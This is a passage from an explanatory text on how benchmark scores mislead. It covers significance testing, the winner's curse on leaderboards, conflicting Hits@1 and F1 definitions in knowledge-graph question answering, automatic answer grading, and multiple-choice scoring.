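The test needs the outputs, or at least a list of which items each system got right, because the totals give only $b - c$. If A solved every question that B solved and 20 more, then $b = 20$, $c = 0$ and the statistic would be 20, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the two systems overlapped as little as possible, then $b = 300$, $c = 280$ and the statistic would be 0.69, which is little evidence of one. Both cases produce the same results table, with 72.0 for A and 70.0 for B.

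McNemar's test works only for items scored as right or wrong. For F1, where an item can score 0.57, a paired t-test on the per-item differences can be used instead. Neither test accounts for variation between repeated runs of one model. Both also treat the questions as a sample from a larger set of possible questions. System A did better on these exact 1,000 questions, and that result has no sampling error, but few readers want to know only that.

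### Why the score to beat is usually too high

Authors naturally choose the best published score as their baseline, which introduces a bias of its own because the top score is often partly due to luck. Suppose that ten equally good systems would each get 70% in the long run, and that each takes a test of 1,000 questions. Chance moves each score by about 1.4 points. If their luck is independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 2.2 points too high on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

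Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how large the effect is on real leaderboards. They took tables that show how every system did on every task and, for each benchmark, repeated the following steps 5,000 times:

1. Draw a random set of tasks, with repeats allowed. For SWE-bench Verified they drew 268 from the 500.
2. Rank all the systems on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the system that comes first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw.

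The average of these differences shows how much the particular tasks in a draw raise the winner's score. Smaller draws are noisier, so Xu and colleagues scale the average down to what they would expect for the full benchmark, then subtract it from the leader's score. They correct the scores for second place, third place and so on in the same way.

The more familiar standard bootstrap would draw as many tasks as the benchmark has. It is unreliable when systems are nearly tied, because small chance differences between their scores in the original data carry over into every draw. In a smaller draw, sampling noise outweighs those differences, so the order of near-equal systems varies as much as it would on a fresh set of tasks.

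Xu and colleagues applied this to 14 benchmarks, which cover programming, customer service, instruction following and the quality of written answers. The leader's score fell by more than 1 point in seven of them. In 12, several systems shared the lead, in the sense that the data could not separate them. Six of the 14 show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Leader's score | After correction | Systems sharing the lead |
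|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the two largest corrections. Adding tasks reduces the bias slowly, since halving it takes about four times as many. The bias is also smaller when the leading system is well ahead of the others, as in Telecom, which has only 114 tasks.

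Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark at random into halves, picking the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. The leader's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, the correction reduced the average error from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical size of the error in a single simulated leaderboard fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction therefore removes most of the bias, but the corrected score for any one leader can still be a point or two off.

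#### Ranks as ranges

The same draws also show how stable each system's rank is. In February 2026, two systems were tied for first on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%. Each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed system did so in 26%. Xu and colleagues give each system a rank interval that contains at least 80% of its ranks across the draws. For the two leaders, this interval runs from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues then form a leading group by going down the leaderboard and adding systems as long as all the intervals share at least one rank. The group has 13 systems, whose intervals all include sixth place. With the more conventional 95% intervals, it grows to 24.

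Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build such intervals from paired comparisons. They test every pair of systems on the same items, using a stricter threshold to allow for the large number of tests, then count how many systems are significantly better or worse than each one. If three of 14 systems are significantly better than a given system and five are significantly worse, its interval runs from fourth to ninth. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when some systems were tied, compared with 66% for standard bootstrap intervals. This supports Xu and colleagues' decision to avoid the bootstrap method. Like McNemar's test, both kinds of interval need item-by-item results.

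The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which Xu and colleagues think luck inflates the two leaders' scores. A new system that is as good as the record holder will usually fall short of the record, and one that narrowly beats it may only have been luckier. Testing both systems on new tasks helps correct for this luck, but re-running the record holder on the same 500 tasks doesn't, because they still include the tasks that happened to suit it.

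## The same metric: Hits@1, Hit and F1

The ranking of two systems can change with the metric, even when they answer the same questions and are graded against the same gold answers. Most KGQA papers report metrics labelled Hits@1 and F1. Each label stands for several formulas, so two numbers in the same column may measure different things.

### The formulas

Let $A_i$ be the set of gold answers to question $i$, $\hat{A}_i$ the set of answers that a system returns, and $\hat{a}_i$ the first answer on its list. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Over $N$ questions,

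$$\text{First-answer Hits@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{a}_i \in A_i\big] \qquad\qquad \text{Hit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{A}_i \cap A_i \neq \emptyset\big]$$

First-answer Hits@1 ignores everything after the first answer. Hit takes in the whole list but gives full credit for a single right answer, however many gold answers are missing and however many wrong answers surround it. Precision, recall and F1 measure what Hit leaves out. In the same notation, they are

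$$P_i = \frac{|\hat{A}_i \cap A_i|}{|\hat{A}_i|} \qquad R_i = \frac{|\hat{A}_i \cap A_i|}{|A_i|} \qquad F_{1,i} = \frac{2\,|\hat{A}_i \cap A_i|}{|\hat{A}_i| + |A_i|}$$

Macro F1 is the average of $F_{1,i}$ over all questions. A question without a single right answer scores 0.

For the Pattinson question, System X returns only *Twilight*, one of the four gold films. System Y returns *Titanic*, which is wrong, followed by all four gold films.

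| | Hit | First-answer Hits@1 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| System Y | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The systems tie on Hit, X wins on first-answer Hits@1, and Y wins easily on F1. A third system that returned 1,000 films, including the four gold ones, would also get a Hit of 1, but its F1 would be 8/1004, or less than 0.01.

### Which score has to be higher

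For any set of outputs, Hit is at least as high as macro F1. If none of the answers returned for a question is right, Hit and F1 are both 0. If at least one is right, Hit is 1 and F1 is at most 1. Since this holds for every question, it also holds for the average. The two averages are equal only if the system returns all the correct answers and no others for every question on which it scores a hit.

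Now suppose that the authors of system A print its Hit beside the F1 of a baseline B. Their printed lead splits into a real lead and a shift, as it did with copied scores:

$$\text{Hit}(A) - F_1(B) = \underbrace{[\text{Hit}(A) - \text{Hit}(B)]}_{\text{real lead}} + \underbrace{[\text{Hit}(B) - F_1(B)]}_{\text{shift}}$$

This shift is never negative, so the mistake can only favor the new system. When Yuan and colleagues re-ran seven KGQA baselines on WebQSP, Hit exceeded F1 by between 4.2 points (ChatKBQA) and 27.2 points (ToG). ToG's Hit (77.20) is higher than the F1 of another system, GCR (75.27), although GCR beats ToG by 14 points on Hit and 25 on F1.

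Hit is also at least as high as first-answer Hits@1, because a list whose first answer is right contains a right answer. First-answer Hits@1 can, however, be higher or lower than F1. System X scores higher on first-answer Hits@1 than on F1 (1 against 0.40), while system Y scores higher on F1 than on first-answer Hits@1 (0.89 against 0).

This happens with real systems too. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-augmented Query Reconstruction for LLM-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, present MemQ, which plans its reasoning in plain English and then assembles a database query from stored fragments. They report a Hits@1 of 84.1 and an F1 of 85.8 on WebQSP, and 80.3 and 83.0 on CWQ. If their Hits@1 were really Hit, both pairs would be impossible. That gives readers a quick check: when a paper's "Hits@1" is lower than its macro F1 for the same outputs, it can't be Hit. (When it is higher,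 it could be either.)

The inequality holds only if both metrics use the same rule for what counts as correct. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), another KGQA paper, computes F1 from shared words instead of shared answers. If the only gold answer is "Water for Elephants" and a system returns "Water for Elephants 2011", its Hit is 0 under exact matching, but its word-level F1 is 6/7, or 0.86, because the two strings share three words.

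### One label, several metrics

Yuan and colleagues examined how four earlier systems had computed the metric. ChatKBQA and MemQ turn the question into a formal query, and the database returns the answers. In RoG and GCR, a language model picks the answers from the results of a graph search.

| System | Label | Counts as a success if |
|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA | Hits@1 | any answer from the first query that runs is a gold answer |
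| MemQ | Hits@1 | the first entity returned is a gold answer |
| RoG | Hits@1 | any answer that the model picks is a gold answer |
| GCR | Hit | any answer that the model picks is a gold answer |

RoG and GCR have different names for the same calculation, while ChatKBQA and MemQ share a metric name but calculate it differently. Published definitions can also mislead. *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), the RoG paper, defines Hits@1 as the share of questions "whose top-1 predicted answer is correct", so even a careful reader would mistake RoG's published 85.7 on WebQSP for a first-answer score. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), the GCR paper, calls the metric Hit and defines it accordingly.

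*GNN-RAG* (2024) reports Hit and first-answer Hits@1 in separate columns, so its results table shows how much a score can change when the two are confused. RoG has a Hit of 85.7 and a first-answer Hits@1 of 80.0 on WebQSP, and 62.6 and 57.8 on CWQ. The paper's own system, also called GNN-RAG, uses a graph neural network, a model that works directly on the graph's structure, to find material for a language model. Its strongest version has a Hit of 90.7, a first-answer Hits@1 of 82.8 and an F1 of 73.5 on WebQSP.

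Later papers report different metrics as Hits@1. Yuan and colleagues give GNN-RAG a Hits@1 of 90.73 on WebQSP, while *Reasoning of Large Language Models over Knowledge Graphs with Super-Relations* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives it 82.8. Both scores are correct under the definition each paper uses, but they differ by about eight points for the same system. Yuan and colleagues re-ran GNN-RAG with the official code, and their scores are within a tenth of a point of the published Hit and F1 on both benchmarks, so re-running does not explain the difference.

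ReKnoS, the system developed by Wang and colleagues, has a Hits@1 of 81.1 on WebQSP. This is 1.1 points above RoG's first-answer score but 4.6 points below RoG's Hit. Which comparison is fair depends on how Wang and colleagues scored ReKnoS. They describe the metric as exact match accuracy, which fits either definition.

The same table has a plainer labelling mistake. Its second pair of columns is labelled GrailQA, another KGQA benchmark, but the scores there for RoG, GNN-RAG and ReKnoS match those reported for them on CWQ elsewhere. ReKnoS's actual Hits@1 on GrailQA is 71.9, but the table shows 58.5.

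Papers still define Hits@1 differently. *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025) defines Hit@1 by the top prediction and reports it together with F1 to allow "direct comparison with prior work". That comparison is valid only for earlier scores that were also based on the top prediction, and RoG's published score was not. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name Hits@1 for the any-answer version.

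### Is the any-answer version a mistake?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, define Hits@1 by the first answer and warn that authors sometimes miscalculate it by checking for any overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. In their example, the correct answer is "apple" and the model answers "pear, apple, banana", which should score 0 but gets 1 when miscalculated. They apply this criticism to RoG, whose published scores they describe as "not calculated in the right way". Their own run of RoG gave 79.5 on WebQSP and 56.7 on CWQ, close to the first-answer scores in *GNN-RAG*.

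Yuan and colleagues instead score every system on whether its answers overlap at all with the correct ones. They check the answers from the first query that runs for systems that query a database, and the set from the first reasoning step for systems in which a language model picks the answers. They argue that a database query returns an unordered set, so which answer is printed first depends on the query engine and does not show that the system prefers it. MemQ's published Hits@1 therefore depends partly on the order in which the database software lists results.

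That is a good argument against reading the first answer as the system's best guess, but the first-answer score is still meaningful. If the engine lists the answers in random order, the chance that a right one comes first equals the precision, the share of returned answers that are right. System Y returned four right films and one wrong one, so its expected first-answer score would be 0.8. Over a whole test set, the first-answer score of a system that lists answers in random order therefore estimates its average precision.

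Scoring one answer per question gives a noisy estimate of average precision. If a third of WebQSP's 1,639 test questions got answer sets that were half right, and the other sets were entirely right or entirely wrong, reshuffling the answers would move the score by about 0.7 points (one standard deviation). The estimate may also be biased, because real engines don't shuffle answers at random. Anyone who has the answer sets can compute average precision exactly, so there is little reason to estimate it this way.

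A worse weakness of the any-answer version is that it doesn't penalize extra answers. Yuan and colleagues ran GCR with and without the step in which a language model filters its candidate answers. On WebQSP, removing the filter raised Hit from 91.68 to 92.13 and lowered F1 from 75.27 to 57.00. On CWQ, Hit rose from 74.64 to 74.99 and F1 fell from 62.94 to 49.65. Somebody who tuned GCR for Hit alone would remove the filter and give users many more wrong answers.

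Adding answers can raise Hit, but deleting them cannot. A third version of GCR, with the filter from Yuan and colleagues' own system, has a Hit of 80.46 on CWQ, compared with 74.99 for unfiltered GCR. Filtering alone could not have caused this increase, so this version must also add answers that the original GCR did not have.

Much of the dispute is about the name. In search engine research, the number after "@" is a cutoff, so Hits@1 should measure whether the top result is right. *SeedER* (2026), a paper on searching knowledge graphs, follows this convention, defining Hit@$k$ as a success if any of the top $k$ results is right and calling the version without a cutoff Hit@any. Yuan and colleagues could reply that the 1 in their metric stands for the first query or reasoning step, but few readers would guess that from a column heading.

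Xu, Chen and colleagues are right that an any-answer score should not be called Hits@1. But Yuan and colleagues' metric is better for systems that return unordered sets, as long as precision or F1 is reported beside it. Hit is also practical when a system answers in running text. *GNN-RAG* gives only Hit in one comparison of language models because it is difficult to tell how many answers such a text contains, and precision can't be calculated without that number.

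### How the ranking changes in one set of re-runs

The results of Yuan and colleagues are useful here because they computed both metrics on the outputs of systems that they ran themselves, with the same snapshot of Freebase. These are the WebQSP scores of the seven re-run baselines and of their own system, RouterKGQA, in the version built on Llama-3.1-8B:

| System | Hit | Macro F1 | F1 on questions with a hit | Rank by Hit | Rank by F1 |
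|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | 91.68 | 75.27 | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| RouterKGQA | 91.15 | 86.38 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| GNN-RAG | 90.73 | 73.49 | 0.81 | 3 | 5 |
| MemQ | 88.74 | 77.90 | 0.88 | 4 | 3 |
| ChatKBQA | 86.33 | 82.13 | 0.95 | 5 | 2 |
| RoG | 86.18 | 70.24 | 0.82 | 6 | 6 |
| PoG | 83.13 | 61.15 | 0.74 | 7 | 7 |
| ToG | 77.20 | 50.04 | 0.65 | 8 | 8 |

GCR beats ChatKBQA by 5.35 points on Hit but loses to it by 6.86 on F1. GCR finds at least one right answer more often, but when ChatKBQA finds one, its answer set is usually nearly perfect. The fourth column shows this as the average F1 on questions with a hit, which equals macro F1 divided by Hit because questions without a hit add nothing to F1. On CWQ, ChatKBQA leads GCR on both metrics.

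Hit and F1 can also be close. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) describes a system that follows a path through the graph and returns every entity at the end of it, so if the path is right, the whole answer set tends to be right too. In a preliminary test on the WebQSP questions for which the system had generated an executable path, its Hit@1 was 80.2 and its F1 was 78.8.

A further experiment by Yuan and colleagues separates the two metrics almost completely. RouterKGQA first predicts a path through the graph and then a set of constraints on the answers. In one of their examples, "Which U.S. president graduated from Harvard and assumed office after 2000?", the path leads to all the presidents, and the constraints select those who meet both conditions.

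Removing the constraints from a version of RouterKGQA without its repair step, which is used when a predicted path leads nowhere, raised Hit on CWQ from 88.05 to 88.28 but lowered F1 from 82.12 to 46.60. Without constraints, the example question gets a list of every president. By 2015, when Freebase's data end, 43 people had held the office, but only George W. Bush and Barack Obama fit the question. The full list therefore scores a Hit of 1 and an F1 of 4/45, or 0.09. Judged by Hit alone, the constraints would seem useless or even slightly harmful, although they raise F1 by more than 35 points.

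#### Reading the table with some care

Yuan and colleagues are comparing their own system with its rivals, and the constraints are one of its main new features, so they have a reason to stress F1, which rewards filtering. Their abstract reports an average gain over the previous best of 3.57 points in F1 and 0.49 in Hits@1. The Hits@1 average combines a gain of 1.50 points on CWQ with scoring 0.53 points below GCR on WebQSP.

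Their re-run of MemQ gave F1 scores of 77.90 on WebQSP and 75.56 on CWQ, below the 85.8 and 83.0 that Xu, Liang and colleagues reported. MemQ's Hits@1 rose from 84.1 to 88.74 on WebQSP and from 80.3 to 88.16 on CWQ, as one would expect when a correct answer in any position counts, not just the first. Both papers average F1 over questions, so the definition of F1 does not explain the drop of more than seven points. Perhaps the gold answers, the matching rule or the copy of Freebase differed.

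The drop matters for the ranking. With Llama-2-7B, the model behind MemQ's published scores, RouterKGQA has F1 scores of 86.43 and 83.72. These are more than eight points above MemQ's re-run scores on both benchmarks, but only 0.6 and 0.7 points above its published scores. A version of MemQ built on Llama-3-8B has published F1 scores of 87.2 and 84.5, both higher than RouterKGQA's with the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. The published scores may be too high, and the re-run may have had a fault. Until somebody finds the cause of the drop, RouterKGQA's lead over MemQ in F1 is doubtful.

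The full results table also mixes these re-run scores with copied ones, to which the authors could not apply their definition of Hits@1. *GNN-RAG* gives the same WebQSP numbers for six of the eight copied baselines and lists them as first-answer scores. One of the six is NSM+h, an older graph-based system that scores 74.30. Its Hit score is probably higher, so RouterKGQA's lead of almost 17 points over it is partly due to the difference in metrics. The lead is unlikely to vanish under a shared metric, since the change of metric added about six points for RoG and eight for GNN-RAG. The table does not show which version of the metric was used for the other two copied baselines, InteractiveKBQA and EffiQA.

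### F1 has several versions too

Macro F1 gives every question the same weight. Micro F1 pools the answers to all questions first, then computes one precision and one recall from the totals:

$$P_\mu = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{A}_i \cap A_i|}{\sum_i |\hat{A}_i|} \qquad R_\mu = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{A}_i \cap A_i|}{\sum_i |A_i|} \qquad F_\mu = \frac{2P_\mu R_\mu}{P_\mu + R_\mu}$$

Questions with many gold answers dominate micro F1. In a test with two questions, one with a single gold answer and one with 99, a system that answers only the first question perfectly has a micro F1 of 0.02, while a system that answers only the second perfectly has a micro F1 of 0.99. Both systems have a macro F1 of 0.50.

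Orogat, Liu and El-Roby (2021), in *CBench*, showed that this choice can change a ranking. They tested six older KGQA systems on QALD, a yearly series of question sets, and computed three kinds of F1. One of these, global F1, counts questions instead of answers. Its precision is the share of attempted questions that the system answered correctly, and its recall is the share of all questions that it answered correctly. In the strict version, a question is correct only if its answer set is perfect, but authors often accept any set with an F1 above 0.

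On QALD-1, the system gAnswer had a global F1 of 0.44, a macro F1 of 0.24 and a micro F1 of 0.18, while WDAqua had 0.31, 0.14 and 0.27. On each of the first five QALD sets, gAnswer scored higher on global and macro F1, and WDAqua scored higher on micro F1. Macro F1 averages the quality of individual answers, so these results contradict Orogat and colleagues' conclusion that WDAqua answered individual questions better. WDAqua's higher micro F1 is more likely the result of doing well on a few questions with very long answer lists.

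The relaxed version of global F1 is never below Hit. A question with an F1 above 0 has at least one right answer, so relaxed global recall equals Hit. Global precision has the same numerator and a denominator that is no larger, so it is at least as high as Hit, and global F1 lies between precision and recall. Macro F1 is never above Hit, so a comparison of one paper's Hit with another's "F1" could be biased in either direction. On QALD-9, raising the threshold for a correct answer from any F1 above 0 to at least 0.1 lowered both systems' global F1 by about 0.04.

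Papers use the name "macro F1" for two different calculations. Xu, Liang and colleagues compute F1 for each question and average the results. Xu, Chen and colleagues say that they average precision and recall over all questions, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. If a system has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 on one question, and the reverse on another, its F1 is 0.40 on both, so the first method gives 0.40. Its average precision and average recall are both 0.625, so the second method gives 0.625. The second method never gives a lower score than the first, because the harmonic mean is a concave function.

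The two papers share a first author, and both report an F1 of 70.1 on WebQSP and 54.7 on CWQ for RoG, marked as their own reproduction. Two different formulas would almost certainly give slightly different scores. Either one of the papers misdescribes its formula, or the later paper reused the earlier paper's scores without recalculating them.

### When F1 adds little

Wang and colleagues chose Hits@1 as their main metric because some of their datasets have only one right answer per question. They argue that F1 is less meaningful for T-REx and zsRE, where a system has to supply a single missing fact. They are right if the system also returns one answer, because Hit, first-answer Hits@1 and F1 are then all 1 or all 0. But F1 can still help detect systems that return extra wrong answers. If a system returns $k$ answers and one is right, F1 is $2/(k+1)$, which is 0.67 for two answers and 0.33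 for five.

Wang and colleagues report both Hits@1 and F1 for three datasets whose questions can have several answers. On GrailQA, KG-Agent scores higher than ToG on Hits@1 (68.9 to 68.7) but lower on F1 (65.3 to 66.6). The researchers take this as a sign that a stronger baseline does not always have the better F1, but this evidence is weak. The 0.2-point difference in Hits@1 amounts to two of the 1,000 questions they sampled, and over five runs the Hits@1 scores of KG-Agent and ToG had standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.5 points. The reversal between GCR and ChatKBQA is much better evidence, because those systems differ by more than five points on each metric.

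### Which metric for which user

A voice assistant that reads out one answer should be judged by first-answer Hits@1. Someone who asks it for a Robert Pattinson film is better off with system X, whose first answer is *Twilight*, than with Y, whose first answer is *Titanic*. This assumes that the system ranks its answers. If it doesn't, the assistant will read out an arbitrary one, and precision gives the chance that it is right.

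Hit suits a system that lists candidate answers for a person or another program to check, because it gives the share of questions on which checking can succeed. The checker's time is limited, so the length of the list should also be reported. If the checker needs every right answer, recall is the better choice.

People who want a complete list with no wrong entries, say of all the films an actor has made, need macro F1. If a missing entry does more harm than a wrong one, as in a list of medicines a patient must avoid, recall should count for more than it does in F1. Micro F1 may be more suitable if the answers will fill a database, since a question with 100 answers produces 100 entries. A program that acts on the result without checking it may need the whole set to be right, which the strict accuracy in the original WebQSP paper measures.

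Authors can report several metrics to serve these different users. *Benchmarking Automated Knowledge Graph Construction from Semi-Structured Data* (2026) reports macro F1, micro F1 and exact-set match side by side and states how failed queries count in each. All three are computed from the same stored outputs, so the extra metrics require no further runs.

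## The same grading: answer matching and automatic graders

All the metrics in the previous section are calculated from answers that have been marked right or wrong. A program usually does the marking, because reading every output from a large test would take too long. Programs differ in which answers they accept as correct.

### Six matching rules

Suppose that a test item asks for the probability of rolling an even number with a fair die. The gold answer is "1/2", the benchmark also lists "0.5" and "one half" as acceptable, and a system returns "The probability is 0.50." Here is how the common matching rules treat this output, roughly from strict to lenient:

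| Rule | What the grader does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Compares the whole output with "1/2", character by character | Wrong |
| Normalised string | Does the same after converting both to lower case and removing punctuation and articles | Wrong |
| Alias list | Also compares the output with "0.5" and "one half" | Wrong |
| Containment | Looks for the gold answer or an alias anywhere in the output | Right |
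| Mathematical equivalence | Extracts the number and checks whether it equals 1/2 | Right |
| Language model as judge | Asks a model whether the output means the same as the gold answer | Right |

The first three rules fail because of the words around the number. If the system had returned only "1/2.", normalisation would have removed the full stop, and if it had returned only "One half", the alias list would have matched it.

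Each rule also makes its own mistakes. A grader that deletes punctuation turns "1/2" into "12", so it accepts "12" as correct. Containment accepts "0.57" because it contains "0.5", and it also accepts "certainly not 0.5". Mathematical equivalence rejects "0.57" but accepts "50%", which containment rejects, so neither rule is always more lenient. Mathematical equivalence doesn't work for film titles.

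Graders often apply several rules in sequence. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on audio, the grader takes the text after the model's last answer tag and compares it with each option. If none matches exactly, the grader picks the first option whose text appears anywhere in the answer. The answer "not a piano but a violin" is therefore graded as "piano" if that option is listed before "violin".

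A model judge grades much more accurately when it has the gold answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took one model's answers to hard problems from MATH, where a rule-based checker can establish whether an answer is correct. They measured how well judges agreed with the checker using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, reached 0.72 when it had to decide for itself whether an answer was correct and 0.98 when it only had to compare the answer with the gold one. With the gold answer, even a model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

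When strong judges graded answers without the gold answer on two exam benchmarks that people had also graded, over 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer, so their results don't carry over to questions like the one about Pattinson's films. They also didn't test whether a system can fool the judge, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

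### A case where the rule hardly matters

The choice of grading rule sometimes makes almost no difference. On 500 WebQSP questions, the KGQA system in *BYOKG-RAG* scored 86.6% by Hit with exact string matching and 86.8% with a model as judge, a difference of one question. On 500 CWQ questions, it scored 73.6% by Hit and 74.2% with the judge, a difference of three questions.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It covers only the totals, so the rules might grade many individual answers differently and still produce nearly equal scores. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also the model that wrote the answers.

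Still, close agreement is to be expected here, because the system reads entity names from the graph and is prompted to list one entity per line without explanation. Its correct answers will therefore usually be spelled the same way as the gold answers. A baseline that answers from memory doesn't have this help and may lose more points to exact matching, so showing that the rule doesn't matter for one's own system doesn't establish that the comparison is unaffected.

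### Regrading 3,751 models in mathematics

The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, ranked openly released language models on several tests. One test, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 difficult problems. The prompt contained five worked examples, each ending with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader searched the model's output for this wording, converted the answer into an algebraic expression and compared it with the reference answer.

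Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at each of these three steps:

- **Extraction.** Some models put the final result in a box, as many mathematics texts do, instead of using the required sentence. The grader often found no answer at all.
- **Parsing.** From the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$, the grader kept only the 0. It could not read "100%", most intervals or matrices.
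- **Comparison.** The grader treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

Hugging Face replaced the grader with a new one, Math-Verify, and evaluated all 3,751 models again. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems, but the ranking changed because some models gained much more than others. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek models nearly tripled, because DeepSeek models typically box their answers. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. In the overall ranking, which includes the other tests, some models rose by 200 places or more, although the top four did not change.

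People who look up a mathematics score want to know whether the model can do mathematics, but the old score also depended on whether it followed a format. That could be defended, since the models had seen the required format five times and did not follow it, and a program that has to read the answer would have the same trouble. Math-Verify is not neutral either, since it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is generous when a problem asks for an exact value.

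### Detectors that mostly measured length

Grading errors can also spread to research that uses the grades as data. A hallucination detector is a program that flags answers in which a language model has made something up. To test one, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE-L, a metric designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the output and the gold answer share in the same order, then computes F1 from its length. Answers that score below 0.3 count as hallucinations.

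This rule penalises long answers. If an output of $n$ words contains the whole gold answer of $g$ words, its precision is $g/n$ and its recall is 1, so

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2g}{g+n}$$

The score is below 0.3 whenever the output is more than 5.7 times as long as the gold answer. "Water for Elephants" has three words, so a correct 18-word sentence that includes the title scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination.

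*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors on answers to questions from three datasets, first with labels from ROUGE-L and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini as judge. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a detector finds a random wrong answer more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for answers by Mistral-7B to questions that people had typed into Google:

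| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels | Rank with ROUGE | Rank with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 1 | 2 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 2 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 3 | 5 |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 4 | 1 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 5 | 4 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 6 | 6 |

Semantic Entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing, moves from fourth place to first. The scores of the two detectors that led under ROUGE correlate strongly with answer length (0.80 for eRank and 0.89 for Eigenscore). They did well partly because the ROUGE labels also depended on length. When the prompt contained example answers and the judge supplied the labels, just flagging questions with long answers gave an average AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral-7B. Of the five published detectors compared, only Semantic Entropy did better,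 at 0.732.

The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, is too high because it divides the drop in perplexity's score by the new score of 0.584. Relative to the old score of 0.852, the drop is 31%. Some scores also rose, so no fixed correction could turn old scores into new ones. For example, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, perplexity's score rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

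The judge made mistakes as well. Three people checked each of 200 answers, a sample that deliberately included disagreements between the judge and ROUGE. They confirmed 74% of the errors the judge reported and 40% of those ROUGE reported. The judge is clearly better, but it raises too many false alarms for its labels to show whether eRank or Eigenscore is the better detector when they differ by 0.009.

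Two teams that both use a judge may still grade by different rules. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination. *CHORD* (2026), a later paper on detectors, also uses a judge because of problems with ROUGE, but it classes refusals with correct answers. A detector that flags refusals will score higher under the first rule than under the second, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

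### Multiple choice: reading an answer or measuring likelihood

These problems can also arise in multiple-choice tests. The gold answer is a single letter, but the harness still has to identify which letter the model chose, and it can do so in two ways.

One way to grade multiple-choice answers is to let the model write a response and search the text for a letter. MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, has up to ten options per question, labelled A to J. According to *ABCD* (2026), the benchmark's standard code first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both searches fail, it takes the last letter from A to J that stands alone. This can be the English word "I", so a response that ends with "I am not sure" is graded as choosing option I.

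Some harnesses use a language model to extract the answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reads each response and returns the answer letter, with text patterns as a fallback. But in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found that extraction by a language model leads to systematic errors, and that the usual evaluation methods often underestimate models.

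The other way is to skip the written response and use the model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the harness can end the prompt with "Answer:" and pick the letter with the highest probability. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. The model's most likely response may begin with "I believe the answer is A", in which case the probabilities of the letters at the first position mean little. Or "A" may have a high probability because it is the article at the start of a likely sentence.

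In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense found that accuracy can differ by up to 11% depending on whether the space after "Answer:" is tokenized with the colon or with the answer letter, and that this choice also changes model rankings.

A variant called cloze scoring does not show the options to the model at all. The harness computes how likely the model finds each option's full text as a continuation of the question, usually averaged over tokens so that long options are not at a disadvantage:

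$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_{o}\ \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log P\big(o_t \mid \text{question},\, o_1,\dots,o_{t-1}\big)$$

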